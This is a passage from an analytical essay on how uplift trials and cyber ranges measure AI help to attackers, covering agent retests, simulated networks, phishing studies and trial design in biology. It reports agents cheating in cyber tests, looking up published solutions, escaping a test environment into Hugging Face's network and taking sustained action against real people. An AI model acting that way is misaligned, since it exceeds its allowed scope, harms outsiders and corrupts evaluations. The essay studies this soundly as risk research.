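*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026) is a case study that shows what onboarding may involve. One of the two researchers, a computer science student with no hacking experience, spent almost a year attempting challenges with an AI agent framework. She found that it made starting easier by giving her an overview of the task and a structure for approaching it. The study can't estimate an effect from one participant, who was also a researcher, but it suggests that beginners may need help deciding what to try as much as help doing it.

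### Why an objective score was not enough

A flag shows whether a particular person succeeded, but it can't make up for a small sample or a floor effect. The RAND results on the harder chains are therefore consistent with either AI having no effect or AI multiplying a very low success rate several times.

Researchers can get more information from each participant by measuring progress or speed. The reverse-engineering experiment found a clear gain with only 24 novices, partly because people can understand a program to different degrees and partly because the researchers compared each person's results with and without AI. But participants can't prove they understand a program by retrieving a hidden string, so researchers have to decide what counts as understanding. Understanding a program is also further from the harm than completing a break-in. When whole tasks are too hard for most participants,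 cyber researchers therefore face some of the same trade-offs as biologists, although they are allowed to record much more of an attack.

Newer AI may remove the floor effect, since Sperisen and colleagues found that agents available in April 2026 could solve each of the RAND challenges in under an hour. If novices can direct such agents successfully, most of the AI group in a repeat of the trial would complete the harder chains and almost nobody in the control group would, a difference that even a small trial could detect.

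Tests of AI alone can't confirm that novices would do this well. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that the AI Security Institute also did not measure help to a human attacker when it had models attack a hardened simulated network. But there is reason to expect agents to help novices more than chatbots did in the trials. The agents in Tang and colleagues' contest planned their own work and chose their own tools, so they did not depend on the detailed instructions that novices had struggled to write.

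## How much does success in a cyber sandbox say about attacks on real systems?

AI agents can now take over simulated company networks without human help, but in most tests nobody was defending those networks. The results show that such attacks are technically possible for a model but are a poor guide to how often one would succeed against a company whose security staff are watching.

### The RAND retest

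In June 2026, Sperisen and colleagues published a retest of the challenges from the RAND trial, which had found no statistically significant uplift for people using chatbots. The researchers gave the challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, running the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. Unlike a chatbot, an agent runs commands itself and uses the results to choose its next step. The agents solved every challenge, each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful hacking knowledge, and the researchers mostly stepped in only when a process hung.

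The trial's result still stands as a measure of what people could do with 2025 chatbots. But by the spring of 2026 that way of using AI was out of date, so the result was no longer a good reason for reassurance. Even at the time of the trial, an attacker could have used an agent instead of a chatbot, because Claude Code was publicly available before the trial began. The retest changed both the models and the way of using them. It didn't include the new models as chatbots or the old ones as agents, so we can't tell from it which change mattered more.

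The reported times and costs may be slightly too low, because not every run started from a clean system. In at least one case, a model saved time and money by building on progress that a different model had already made on the target. Sperisen and colleagues treat this as a warning that agents could exploit systems that earlier attackers have left partly compromised.

### Is it still uplift if the agent does the work?

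The retest had no participants, so it did not measure uplift. Sperisen and colleagues infer that anyone who can install Claude Code could now solve these challenges, though they acknowledge that some non-technical people may find the installation daunting. The inference is plausible because the prompts needed no expertise, but the researchers who typed them knew that the challenges had solutions and could tell when a process had hung.

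The definition of uplift still applies when a person only starts the agent, because one can still compare people who have the agent with people who don't. But the result then depends on how often the agent succeeds and how many people can get it to work. If an agent solves a challenge 90% of the time, and 80% of novices manage to install it and get it to cooperate, about 72% of novices would succeed, whether or not they understood anything about the attack. A company could reduce this uplift without making the model less capable, by checking its customers more carefully or making refusals harder to get around.

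AI helped less in a smaller study where people still did the work themselves. In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, Che, Poveda and colleagues had 38 novices make 101 attempts at eight attack tasks, with either AI-written code or the internet alone. Those with the code got 0.88 steps further on average (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71). The advantage was not statistically significant in a second analysis that combined the results task by task, so the evidence for even this modest gain is not very strong.

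Che and colleagues also report that weaker performers gained most. Among people who did tasks both with and without AI, those below the 60th percentile closed 47% of the gap to the top performers when they used AI. If the researchers ranked people by their results without AI, some of this improvement would have appeared even if AI had no effect, as with people selected for low first ratings in a persuasion experiment.

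The evidence on whether agents help novices most is also mixed. SecurityBrief's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports large gains for experienced teams in the Hack The Box contest and weaker results for less skilled ones. Other figures from the contest showed the advantage shrinking as skill increased, and without random assignment neither account is conclusive.

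### Taking over a simulated network

A cyber range is a simulated network for trying a whole attack without touching real systems. The AI Security Institute (AISI) built one called The Last Ones, which simulates a 32-step attack on a company network. AISI estimates the attack would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts and completing 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment.

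AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes later tests of a newer version of Mythos Preview. In December, AISI reported on a much harder range called Zero Energy. The table gives the results on all three ranges. The Zero Energy run counts come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

| Range | Model | Successful attempts |
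|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | None |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

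The rise from three to six successes on The Last Ones could easily be chance. If the two models were equally good, the newer one would still come out ahead by at least that much almost one time in five. The jump on Zero Energy is too large to be explained by chance.

The first two ranges were easy targets because the model began with access to the network, no defender responded, and the model lost nothing by setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks when given access. It could not be sure how the model would do against well-defended ones.

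Zero Energy removes some of these weaknesses. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the range has stronger security controls and no planted route to the goal. The models had to find vulnerabilities that its builders did not know about, which is much more like a real attack than solving a puzzle. Help Net Security gives a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168 per success for GPT-6.2 Astra.

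The range had automatic protection on its computers but no security team, and neither people nor AI responded to alarms. It also lacked cloud services, real users and old, forgotten systems. A set-up mistake gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended, although they had no login details. AISI plans a new version with two starting points, one inside the network and one outside.

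The twelve successes in twelve attempts were all on the same network, so they show that GPT-6.2 Astra can reliably break into Zero Energy, but not that it could break into twelve different companies. If the models had relied on one mistake that happened to be present in this network, more runs on it would only have repeated the success. A single attempt on each of ten networks would be a better guide to attacks in general than ten attempts on the same one.

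In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, the deputy technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) also cautioned that the results do not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation or show that it could evade a capable security team. But he noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. That seems more worrying, because criminals can usually choose whom to attack.

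### What happens when someone defends?

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly by running attacks by Claude Opus 4.6 with and without AI defenders. On two simpler ranges, the weaker defence protected one machine and the stronger one protected all of them. On two professional exercises, the weaker defence used a small specialised model and the stronger one used Opus 4.6.

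| Simulated network | No defender | Weaker defence | Stronger defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 machines | 6 of 6 flags captured | 4 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| 30 machines | 20 of 30 flags captured | 18 to 21 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Company exercise | 11 of 13 machines taken over | 11 of 13 | 6 of 13 |
| Military exercise | 16 machines taken over | None | None |

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues conclude that defenders cut the attacker's success to between 0% and 55%. That range leaves out several of their results. Protecting one machine out of 30 made almost no difference, and the small model did not reduce the number of machines lost in the company exercise. Against the stronger defence in that exercise, the attacker still gained control of the company's central accounts, but took about 12 hours instead of four.

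The military exercise, which looks like the clearest success for the defenders, gave the attacker much less time when a defender was present. Without a defender, the attacker needed about 48 hours over several sessions to take over the 16 machines, and it took only three in its first session, which lasted just over four hours. The two defended sessions lasted about seven hours and under five hours. A fair comparison is therefore closer to three machines taken without a defender and none with one. The researchers attribute the attacker's failure against the small defending model mainly to strong passwords and other protections that were already in place.

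On the 30-machine network, the stronger defences worked by making every server unreachable. This kept the attacker out, but a real company would also have lost its website and email. The score counted only the flags the attacker captured, so a defender could get full marks despite this disruption.

The conditions in the two exercises also favoured the defenders, who had a 30-minute head start, a full description of the network and the administrators' passwords. Real defenders know their own systems, but they rarely know that an attack will start in half an hour. The attacker was also very noisy, setting off more than 4,000 alerts within 32 minutes in the military exercise. A more careful attacker might be much harder to stop.

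Each condition had only one or two runs, and the researchers work for companies that sell security AI and cyber ranges. The experiments are still good evidence that a success rate from an undefended range cannot be applied directly to a defended network. But there are too few experiments, and their results depend too much on how each defence was set up, to show how far the rate would fall.

### Finding a target and a reason to attack

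In most tests, someone tells the agent what to attack and how to recognise success. *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*, by the security company Irregular, reports that models solved nine of ten web challenges under these conditions. Irregular points out that a clear definition of success keeps agents working after partial progress, whereas in real attacks, attackers often cannot tell how much progress they have made. It therefore also tested agents that had to find and prioritise targets themselves, although a flag still marked success.

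Calcalist reports that when agents had no predefined target, success rates fell sharply and each successful breach cost at least twice as much. Doubling the cost of an attack that takes only a few dollars would hardly deter anyone. The lower success rate matters more to an attacker who wants one particular organisation than to one who will take any victim. If an attack had a 1% chance of success against each company and the attempts were independent, someone who tried it on 300 companies would have about a 95% chance of getting into at least one.

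A real attacker also needs a reason to attack and a way to profit, such as getting a ransom paid, and must accept the risk of prison. Sandbox tests leave out these obstacles, so they are a poor guide to how many attacks will happen, but the obstacles don't make any single attack harder. Cheap agents may make them matter less, because an attack that costs $168 can be worth trying even if it rarely makes money.

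Agents can also succeed in a sandbox by cheating. In July 2026, AISI reported that every model it had checked sometimes cheated in its cyber tests by taking actions outside the scope of the task. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues had to discard a run in which an agent looked up published solutions. A real company's network has no published solution, so counting such runs would overstate what the agent can do. But an agent that ignores a test's rules may also be showing resourcefulness that would help a real attacker.

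### Clicks on phishing emails

Most of AISI's range results come from tests that start after the attacker has entered the network. Attackers often get in by phishing, which means sending a deceptive message to get someone to open a link or give up a password. Researchers can test phishing on real people who have agreed to take part, and record whether they click.

In a 2024 experiment, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues sent phishing emails to 101 people in four groups. The click rate was 12% for generic emails, 54% for emails written by human experts, 54% for emails produced entirely by AI, and 56% for AI emails that a person had checked. With about 25 people in each group, the true rates for expert and AI emails could differ by 25 percentage points in either direction. The gap between 54% and 12% is much clearer, but it mixes the effect of AI with the effect of tailoring an email to its recipient.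 A person can also tailor emails, so AI would mostly save a skilled attacker time.

In a 2025 follow-up, Heiding and Lermen tested AI-written emails on 108 older volunteers, and about 11% fell for them. The experiment had no comparison group that received human-written emails, so it cannot measure uplift. The difference between 54% and 11% shows how much click rates depend on the message and the audience.

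A click is a real act by the victim, but the researchers' links were harmless, and a click alone does not give an attacker control of anything. Multiplying a click rate by the success rate on a cyber range would not give the success rate of a whole attack, because an email filter might stop the message, or the person who clicks might not have access to anything useful.

### Attacks outside the sandbox

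Several real cases show that AI agents can attack systems outside a test environment. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) lists an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in autumn 2025, in which AI did almost all the work. In July 2026, OpenAI's models left their test environment and entered a network belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, suspected Chinese attackers reportedly used autonomous AI against several government organisations in an Asian country. Booz Allen is a consultancy that urges the United States to develop AI for attack and defence, so its claim that these cases mark a new era should be read with some caution. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) adds recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department.

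These cases show that such attacks are possible, but without a control arm they can't show how much AI helped. We also don't know how many attempts failed. Three public successes could come from five attempts or from 5,000, which would imply very different risks to a typical company.

The known cases are not a random sample either. An AI company can detect misuse of its own models but usually not of a model an attacker runs on their own computers. Victims are more likely to notice clumsy attacks than careful ones, and may never find out whether AI was involved. The public record could therefore understate the number of AI-assisted attacks and give a misleading picture of how they usually go.

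Even the outcome of an attack can be hard to classify. Booz Allen describes the Hugging Face case as a completed intrusion, while The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Hugging Face fended off the attack with real effort. Both could be true if the models got in and the company then stopped them.

*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) reports that in a small number of runs, agents in an AISI cyber test went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. Like the Hugging Face case, this is poor evidence of uplift to criminals, because no human attacker was trying to harm the victims.

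The incident shows a conflict between safety and realism. AISI had given the agents internet access because a human attacker would have it. After the incident, AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened its controls, and ran the later Zero Energy tests with the internet off. A sealed range protects outsiders but removes tools that a real attacker could use.

### In which direction does a sandbox mislead?

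AISI describes its Zero Energy results as "a floor, not a ceiling". That is a reasonable description of the models' abilities, since better software around the model, a larger budget or a person guiding the agent could all improve the results. But they are not a floor for success against real companies, because a security team might stop the agent, and nobody tried to stop it on the range. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards, so the results overstate what an ordinary customer could do with the models.

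A sandbox result is therefore more likely to overstate the chance of a successful attack on one well-defended organisation. It may well understate the danger to poorly defended organisations as a whole, because an attacker can run many agents at once and needs only a few to succeed. Old results understate that danger further, as the RAND retest showed within months of the trial.

Cyber trials can routinely measure a whole task in a controlled setting, and with the owner's consent, researchers can also test on a real system or a close copy of one. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues cite a test in which an AI system searched for weaknesses on a university network of 8,000 machines and outperformed nine of ten human participants. AISI ran its search for weak settings on a test copy of its own platform, with the same detection systems as the live one, and every model found something worth fixing.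 Both tests were much closer to a real attack than a range is, but neither was an uplift trial.

An uplift trial on real systems would be possible, since many organisations already pay professionals to attack their live networks and report the weaknesses. Researchers could randomly assign consenting organisations to testers with or without AI agents, keep the timing secret from the security staff, and record whether the testers reached an agreed goal before anyone stopped them. This would measure uplift against real defenders, though only for professionals. Novices would be harder to test, since few companies would let an amateur with an AI agent attack a network they depend on.

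## Which causes of the measurement gap in biology could be removed?

Researchers could remove or reduce every cause of biology's measurement gap except the rule that no trial may produce the harm itself. So far, trials have left out steps of a real attempt, recruited too few people, and taken so long that their results describe old models. The laboratory trials have recruited beginners, many of whom used AI poorly, and keeping AI away from the control arm is getting harder. Money or better design would help with each of these problems, but most remedies need more participants, so a trial of today's size could not adopt them all.

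Many of the same problems affect uplift trials outside biology. In July and August 2025, Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had run or were running such trials. Six of the 16 studies they discussed were about biology, and the others covered software engineering, cybersecurity, medicine, social science and other fields. The median study had 110 participants, and only three studies had more than 1,000. The interviews are a good guide to what can go wrong, but not to how often it does. Only 16 of the 53 people approached took part, and only one of the 16 worked for an AI company. Persuasion is not among the fields listed, so the interviews provide little direct evidence about it.

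### Stand-ins for the harm

Participants in biology trials have to work with a harmless stand-in for a dangerous agent. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) warn in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological danger, that work on a benign agent may imperfectly simulate the route to a dangerous one. More funding would not remove this limitation. Researchers could narrow the gap, but not close it, by choosing a stand-in that shares more of the difficult steps.

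Persuasion and cyber trials have a milder version of the problem. Researchers aren't allowed to defraud people of their savings or break into a company without its consent, but they can work up to these harms in steps. They can offer participants a larger bonus and see whether a chatbot still persuades them to give it away, or ask a company for permission to attack one server and later its whole network. Researchers can't work up to making a pathogen that spreads between people in the same way, because making it even once creates the danger.

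### Steps that trials leave out

In the largest laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues did not ask participants to obtain materials or set up a laboratory. They also separated the tasks. For example, the organisers supplied the plasmids for producing the virus, so someone whose cloning had failed could still attempt that step. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the results therefore can't show whether anyone could complete a whole project.

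One could try to estimate the effect on the whole project by multiplying the success rates of its steps, since small gains on independent steps compound. If AI raises the success rate on each of five such steps from 60% to 66%, a ratio of 1.1, the rate for the whole project rises from 7.8% to 12.5%, a ratio of 1.6.

This calculation can greatly overestimate uplift if one step is a bottleneck. Suppose only 5% of people can do the hardest step, AI does not help with it, and those people could do the other four steps anyway. Then 5% succeed with or without AI, no matter how much it helps everyone else with the other four steps. The calculation can also underestimate uplift. If AI helps only with the hardest step and doubles the number of people who can do it, overall success could double, yet a trial of the four easier steps would find no uplift.

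Multiplying the ratios for each step can also mislead when no step stands out. If the same 60% of people pass all five steps without AI, and the same 66% pass all five with it, the overall ratio is 1.1, not the 1.6 that multiplication gives. In Hong and colleagues' trial, the ratio probably lies between these extremes, since the same few people tended to pass the harder tasks. The AI group was ahead at 21 of 22 steps but not at the final step of cloning. Cloning may have been a bottleneck that AI did little to relieve, but so few people finished that chance could also explain the result.

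A better design could identify the bottlenecks. The organisers would randomly assign some participants to use their own product from each task in the next one, and give others a correct product to start with partway through. The first group would show how often people complete the whole sequence, and the second would show how hard the later tasks are for people who did not have to complete the earlier ones. Because very few people in the first group would succeed, the trial would need many more participants than Hong and colleagues had.

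Even a complete sequence would cover only one route to the goal. A practitioner Paskov and colleagues interviewed pointed out that finding no uplift on one route does not rule it out on the others. This is a particular problem in biology, because a laboratory may be able to afford the equipment for only one of several techniques. Cyber researchers can add routes more cheaply by changing the software on a simulated network, but they worry about realism too. "If it's not realistic, then who cares about the uplift that's given?" said a practitioner working on a cybersecurity study. Persuasion trials have fewer steps to leave out, since the conversation can lead directly to the donation, and the main one missing is getting an unpaid stranger to start talking.

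### Too few participants

The usual formula for the number of people a trial needs in each arm is

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ is the success rate without AI and p₂ the rate with it. The number 7.85 comes from requiring 80% power and a two-sided significance threshold of 5%. For a rise from 5% to 10%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.1375 / 0.0025, or about 430 people per arm. Because the difference is squared, the required number grows quickly as the effect gets smaller.

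| Success rate without AI | Success rate with AI | People needed in each arm |
|---|---|---|
| 6.6% | 22% | 77 |
| 5% | 10% | 430 |
| 6.6% | 9.4% | 1,500 |
| 5% | 7% | 2,200 |

The first row uses the size of Hong and colleagues' trial and the success rate of its control arm. With 77 people per arm, the trial could reliably detect an increase only if AI more than tripled the success rate, to roughly 22%. The third row uses the ratio of 1.42 that Hong and colleagues estimated for a typical task. If AI had the same effect on the whole sequence, a trial would need about 3,000 people to detect it.

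Hong and colleagues used one-sided tests, which can detect only an improvement and therefore have somewhat more power. Even so, they calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success (a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%) and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling (a rise to about 17%).

The trial was too small because its organisers, like the forecasters in Parry and colleagues' survey, expected far more people to succeed than did. At the success rates the organisers planned for, about 75 people per arm would have been enough. Hong and colleagues suggest larger pilot studies to better estimate how many beginners succeed, or longer trials to give more of them time to finish.

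Choosing a task of medium difficulty would also help. About 55% of the control arm succeeded at cell culture, and at that rate 77 people per arm are enough to detect a rise to about 76%, which is 1.4 times the control rate. On the whole sequence, success would have to reach 3.3 times the control rate to be detected. But a task that half of all beginners can complete is probably not what prevents them from making a weapon.

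The number of participants a trial needs depends on the smallest effect that would matter. In his account for METR, Luca Righetti, a senior author of the trial, mentions 15 percentage points as an example of a larger uplift that a future trial might find. A repeat of the same size, with 77 people per arm, could just about detect that. But it would usually miss an increase of five points, which would also be alarming if each success could cause an epidemic.

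Persuasion researchers can recruit enough people because they need each one only briefly. Participants in Hong and colleagues' biology trial attended an average of 37 four-hour sessions, or about 22,600 hours in total. In that time, researchers could have held nearly 100,000 fourteen-minute conversations, more than Hackenburg and colleagues needed for all three of their 2025 attitude experiments. Persuasion researchers also use numerical ratings, which record small changes, whereas a participant who almost produces a virus counts as a failure.

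Cyber trials have been about as small as the biology trial, but they would be much easier to enlarge. In the RAND trial, each person worked for eight hours. A trial of that length with 430 people per arm would take about 6,900 hours of participants' time, less than a third of what the biology trial used.

### Results that go out of date

The biology trial cost $1.9 million. Righetti thinks cost is less of an obstacle than people assume, since by his figures one leading biology benchmark cost $2.9 million and another an estimated $0.4 million. A benchmark can be rerun on new models, but he argues that it loses much of its value once models beat the experts, which often happens within months. He thinks the main barrier is a shortage of people who can run such trials well.

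A trial large enough to detect smaller effects would still be expensive. The 2025 trial cost about $12,400 per participant. At that rate, a trial with 430 people per arm would cost nearly $11 million, though it might cost less because some expenses, such as designing the tasks, don't grow with the number of participants. Righetti suggests that AI companies could pool funds or that government AI safety institutes could run the trials. The cost does not seem prohibitive if several companies share it.

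The time it takes to run and publish a biology trial is harder to reduce. Four frontier models came out during the trial, and the organisers gave the AI group two of them, GPT-5 on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the end. The trial therefore measured access to a changing set of models, and Hong and colleagues' paper appeared six months after the last session. Cyber results can become outdated just as quickly, as the retest of RAND's challenges with AI agents showed. Persuasion results become outdated too, but researchers can repeat a short online experiment far more easily.

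A model can also change during a trial without notice. A cybersecurity researcher told Paskov and colleagues that what seemed to be the same model had begun to refuse more requests, and that the earlier version was no longer available. Paskov and colleagues identify nine challenges and classify only this one as specific to language models, since a drug doesn't change halfway through a clinical trial. The practitioners propose that AI companies guarantee researchers a fixed version for the length of a study, which requires cooperation more than money.

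Righetti proposes in-depth trials perhaps twice a year, with benchmarks to check each new model in between. If decision-makers needed constant evidence, a single trial could run continuously and recruit new participants as models came out. He limits the proposal to releases that are meaningfully reversible. If a trial finds a danger a few months after release, a company can still tighten the safeguards on a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall one that people have downloaded.

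More frequent trials would not solve the problem of statistical power. Two trials a year of the 2025 size would take about three years to reach 430 people per arm, and the combined result would average over several generations of models. A continuous trial could ease this by comparing several models with the same control arm, because people without AI should do about as well next year as this year if the tasks, recruitment and their resources stay the same.

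### Beginners instead of experts

Trials of misuse can't recruit real attackers. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees described using students or professionals instead, whose motives and constraints differ from those of attackers. Cost also affects whom researchers recruit. One interviewee studied AI in legal work with law students because practising lawyers' time was too expensive.

Testing beginners in biology trials answers an important question, but it doesn't show how much AI helps other people. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* distinguishes lone actors, organised groups, insiders and states, and suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more than complete novices because they can ask better questions. Well-resourced groups may gain less in relative terms and still become more dangerous. For example, raising an expert team's chance of success from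 50% to 55% would multiply it by only 1.1 but add five percentage points, while doubling a beginner's chance from 1% to 2% would add one.

Hong and colleagues found no clear evidence that prior biology experience changed the effect of AI on success at cell culture (p = 0.27). We can infer almost nothing about experts from this, because nobody in the trial had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. A test of nonverbal reasoning predicted success about equally strongly in both arms, so there is no sign that AI made up for differences in general ability, but this is weak evidence because each arm had only about 77 people.

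Participants also worked alone, and the organisers blocked email and messaging to prevent outside help. Members of a real group could divide the work. A trial of teams would need more people, because each team would count as a single success or failure. With 430 teams of three per arm, it would need about 2,600 participants.

Righetti wants researchers to start piloting expert trials now, even though such trials would need closer oversight and participants who are hard to recruit. Someone interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested a way to study experts without hiring them. Companies often release products in stages, and the staggered timing could serve as an experiment. An AI company could randomly choose which biology laboratories get a new model first, then compare how quickly laboratories with and without it complete a routine procedure. This would measure uplift in legitimate work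 by trained people and test whether experts gain more or less from AI than beginners do, but it would not show whether the experts could make a weapon.

Persuasion trials mostly avoid the problem of recruiting the right attacker. When a chatbot does the persuading, the skill of the people running the campaign matters much less, and researchers need to recruit members of its audience instead. For cyberattack trials, researchers can find skilled, law-abiding substitutes for expert attackers because companies already pay professionals to attack their networks.

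### Poor use of AI

The result of an uplift trial depends on both what the model can do and how well people use it. In Hong and colleagues' trial, the AI group sent an average of 23 prompts a day, so most participants used the models. But they had only four hours of training, and many may not have used the models well.

One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that a person who had never used generative AI would probably show little uplift, but might succeed at the same task after six months of learning about it. Another complained that people confuse how well users do with a model today and how well they would do after a few years of practice. An ordinary trial measures only the first, but a company deciding whether to release a model that people will use for years also needs to know the second.

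A third arm could help separate the limits of the model from participants' lack of skill in using it. One group would have only the internet, another would have AI with the usual short introduction, and the third would have AI with either several weeks of training or a specialist to operate it for them. The difference between the two AI groups would show how much results improve when people use the same model more skillfully. If the difference was small, researchers could be more confident that a disappointing result reflects the limits of the model.

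Training participants to use AI can introduce bias. McCaslin and colleagues warn that if only the AI group is trained, the lessons may also teach some biology, and the measured uplift from AI would then include the effect of that teaching. Hong and colleagues avoided this by training everyone before assigning the groups. In a design with a third arm, the groups not trained to use AI could spend the same time on lessons about searching the web.

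Practitioners interviewed by McCaslin and colleagues said that participants usually use AI less than researchers expect, but that some rely on it so heavily that they forget they can also search the internet. Training participants therefore doesn't necessarily mean encouraging them to use AI more. Better tools might help more than training. McCaslin and colleagues mention live video from the laboratory bench, which could show a model what a beginner fails to describe.

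In persuasion, the problem almost disappears when the chatbot writes every message. It affected the cyber trials in which people had to get advice from a chatbot, and agents that plan their own work may reduce it. Better software would reduce the problem less in biology, because participants still have to do the work by hand unless a robot does it.

### AI in the control arm

Four of the 76 people in Hong and colleagues' control arm reported occasional use of AI, although the organisers had blocked chatbots. Excluding them did not change any conclusion. Such a small breach could hardly have mattered, because even if those four had received the full benefit of AI, a true effect of 10 percentage points would have appeared as about 9.5.

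Control participants may have underreported their AI use, since they had agreed not to use any. Interviewees suggested an amnesty after the study, so that people could admit to breaking the rules without penalty. But only widespread cheating would hide a large effect. If a fifth of the control arm had used AI fully, an effect of 10 points would still have appeared as 8.

Keeping the groups in separate spaces can make the effects of contaminated equipment look like an effect of AI. Hong and colleagues separated their two groups, which made it harder for one group to pass on the models' advice to the other. McCaslin and colleagues note that one person's mistake can contaminate shared equipment and spoil other people's samples. If that happened in one group's space, it would lower only that group's success rate. There is no sign that it did, but researchers could guard against it by splitting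 each group across several rooms.

Deciding what the control arm should have access to is harder. Some developers try to limit it to the online resources of 2023, but McCaslin and colleagues point out that many search engines now include AI and return some pages written by it. A would-be attacker can also use older AI models, so a company about to release a new model may want to know what it adds to them. A trial can't measure this if its control arm has no AI.

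Comparing each model only with the one before it, however, risks missing a large increase that builds up in small steps. Suppose the success rate is 5% without AI and each of five successive models adds two percentage points. A trial would need about 2,200 people per arm to detect the first increase. By the fifth model the success rate has tripled to 15%, and a trial comparing that model with no AI could detect the difference with about 140 people per arm. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees called this the "boiling frog" problem. It is a good reason to keep a control arm without AI, even as working without AI becomes less realistic.

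Persuasion trials can more easily control what participants see, because a conversation lasts only minutes. They can also hide whether participants are talking with a person or an AI. In biology and cyber trials, participants have to know they have AI in order to use it, so their expectations may affect how hard they work or how much they trust the answers.

### Missing details in published results

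Readers often can't tell which of these problems affected a trial. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that AI companies' reports on their models leave basic facts about uplift studies unclear: "Did they have a day to do the task? A week?" Three of the 16 studies discussed in the interviews were never expected to be published, for commercial or security reasons.

The STREAM standard addresses part of this. Its first version, developed with advice from 23 experts, has 28 criteria covering matters such as which danger a test is relevant to, how the testers got the best performance out of the model, and how well people did on the same test. A report earns one point for each criterion it meets and half a point for each it partly meets. Under one criterion, the report should state which results would have changed the developer's conclusion and whether the developer wrote these down beforehand.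 If some details are too dangerous to publish, the developer should show them to an independent body, such as a government institute, and publish that body's statement.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares recent reports with the standard and finds that companies still neglect parts of it but could easily improve their reporting by learning from each other.

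STREAM so far covers benchmarks and gives only preliminary advice on uplift trials. It recommends that researchers report how they chose the task and recruited participants, what training in AI the participants had, whether the model's safeguards were on, and what size of effect the trial could detect. Publishing these facts would help outsiders avoid reading a small trial's null result as proof of safety, though it would not make the trial more like a real attack.

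The table shows which domains share each cause of the gap and what could remove it in biology.

| Cause | Biology | Persuasion | Cyber | Remedy in biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trial may produce the harm | Yes | Partly | Partly | None |
| Trials leave out steps | Yes | Partly: researchers pay people to start the conversation | Yes | Design, but only for steps that are safe to include |
| Too few participants | Yes | Rarely | Yes, but cheaper to fix | Money, or tasks of medium difficulty |
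| Results go out of date | Yes | Yes, but easy to repeat | Yes | Money and trained staff, in part |
| Beginners stand in for experts | Yes | No, if AI does the persuading | Partly: professional testers are available | Money and design |
| People use AI poorly | Yes | No, if AI writes the messages | Yes with chatbots, probably less with agents | Design: better training and tools |
| The control arm uses AI | Slightly so far | Rarely | Possible, but easier to prevent in a one-day trial | Design: supervised devices and a fixed reference group |

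## Can a substitute outcome be trusted when the real one cannot be observed?

A substitute outcome can be trusted if earlier trials measured both it and the real outcome, and effects on the substitute predicted effects on the real one. In biology, researchers can check whether a substitute predicts performance in harmless laboratory work. They can't check whether that performance predicts success at making a weapon, so any conclusion about this depends on an argument about how the two tasks are related.

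### How medicine tests its substitutes

Strokes and deaths take years to count, so drug trials often measure something quicker, such as blood pressure, which medical researchers call a surrogate endpoint. Manyara, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, ask for two kinds of evidence before anyone relies on a surrogate. Patients with better surrogate results should tend to have better real outcomes, and treatments that improve the surrogate more should also improve the real outcome more. The first kind is not enough by itself. For example, people who carry lighters get lung cancer more often because many of them smoke, so taking away their lighters would not protect them.

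Drug trials support using blood pressure as a substitute outcome. An analysis of 123 trials with 613,815 participants found that the more a treatment lowered systolic pressure, the more it reduced strokes, heart failure and deaths. But the benefit differed between classes of drugs, and Manyara and colleagues want separate evidence before anyone assumes the same relation for renal denervation, a procedure that disables nerves to the kidneys.

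Many surrogate outcomes predict the real outcome poorly. In a review of cancer trials that Manyara and colleagues cite, treatment effects on 52% of the surrogates correlated only weakly with effects on survival (0.7 or less), while 23% of the surrogates had a high correlation (0.85 or more). Researchers also often fail to discuss whether a surrogate is valid. Of 109 reports from 2005 and 2006 on trials with a surrogate as the primary outcome, only 37 did so.

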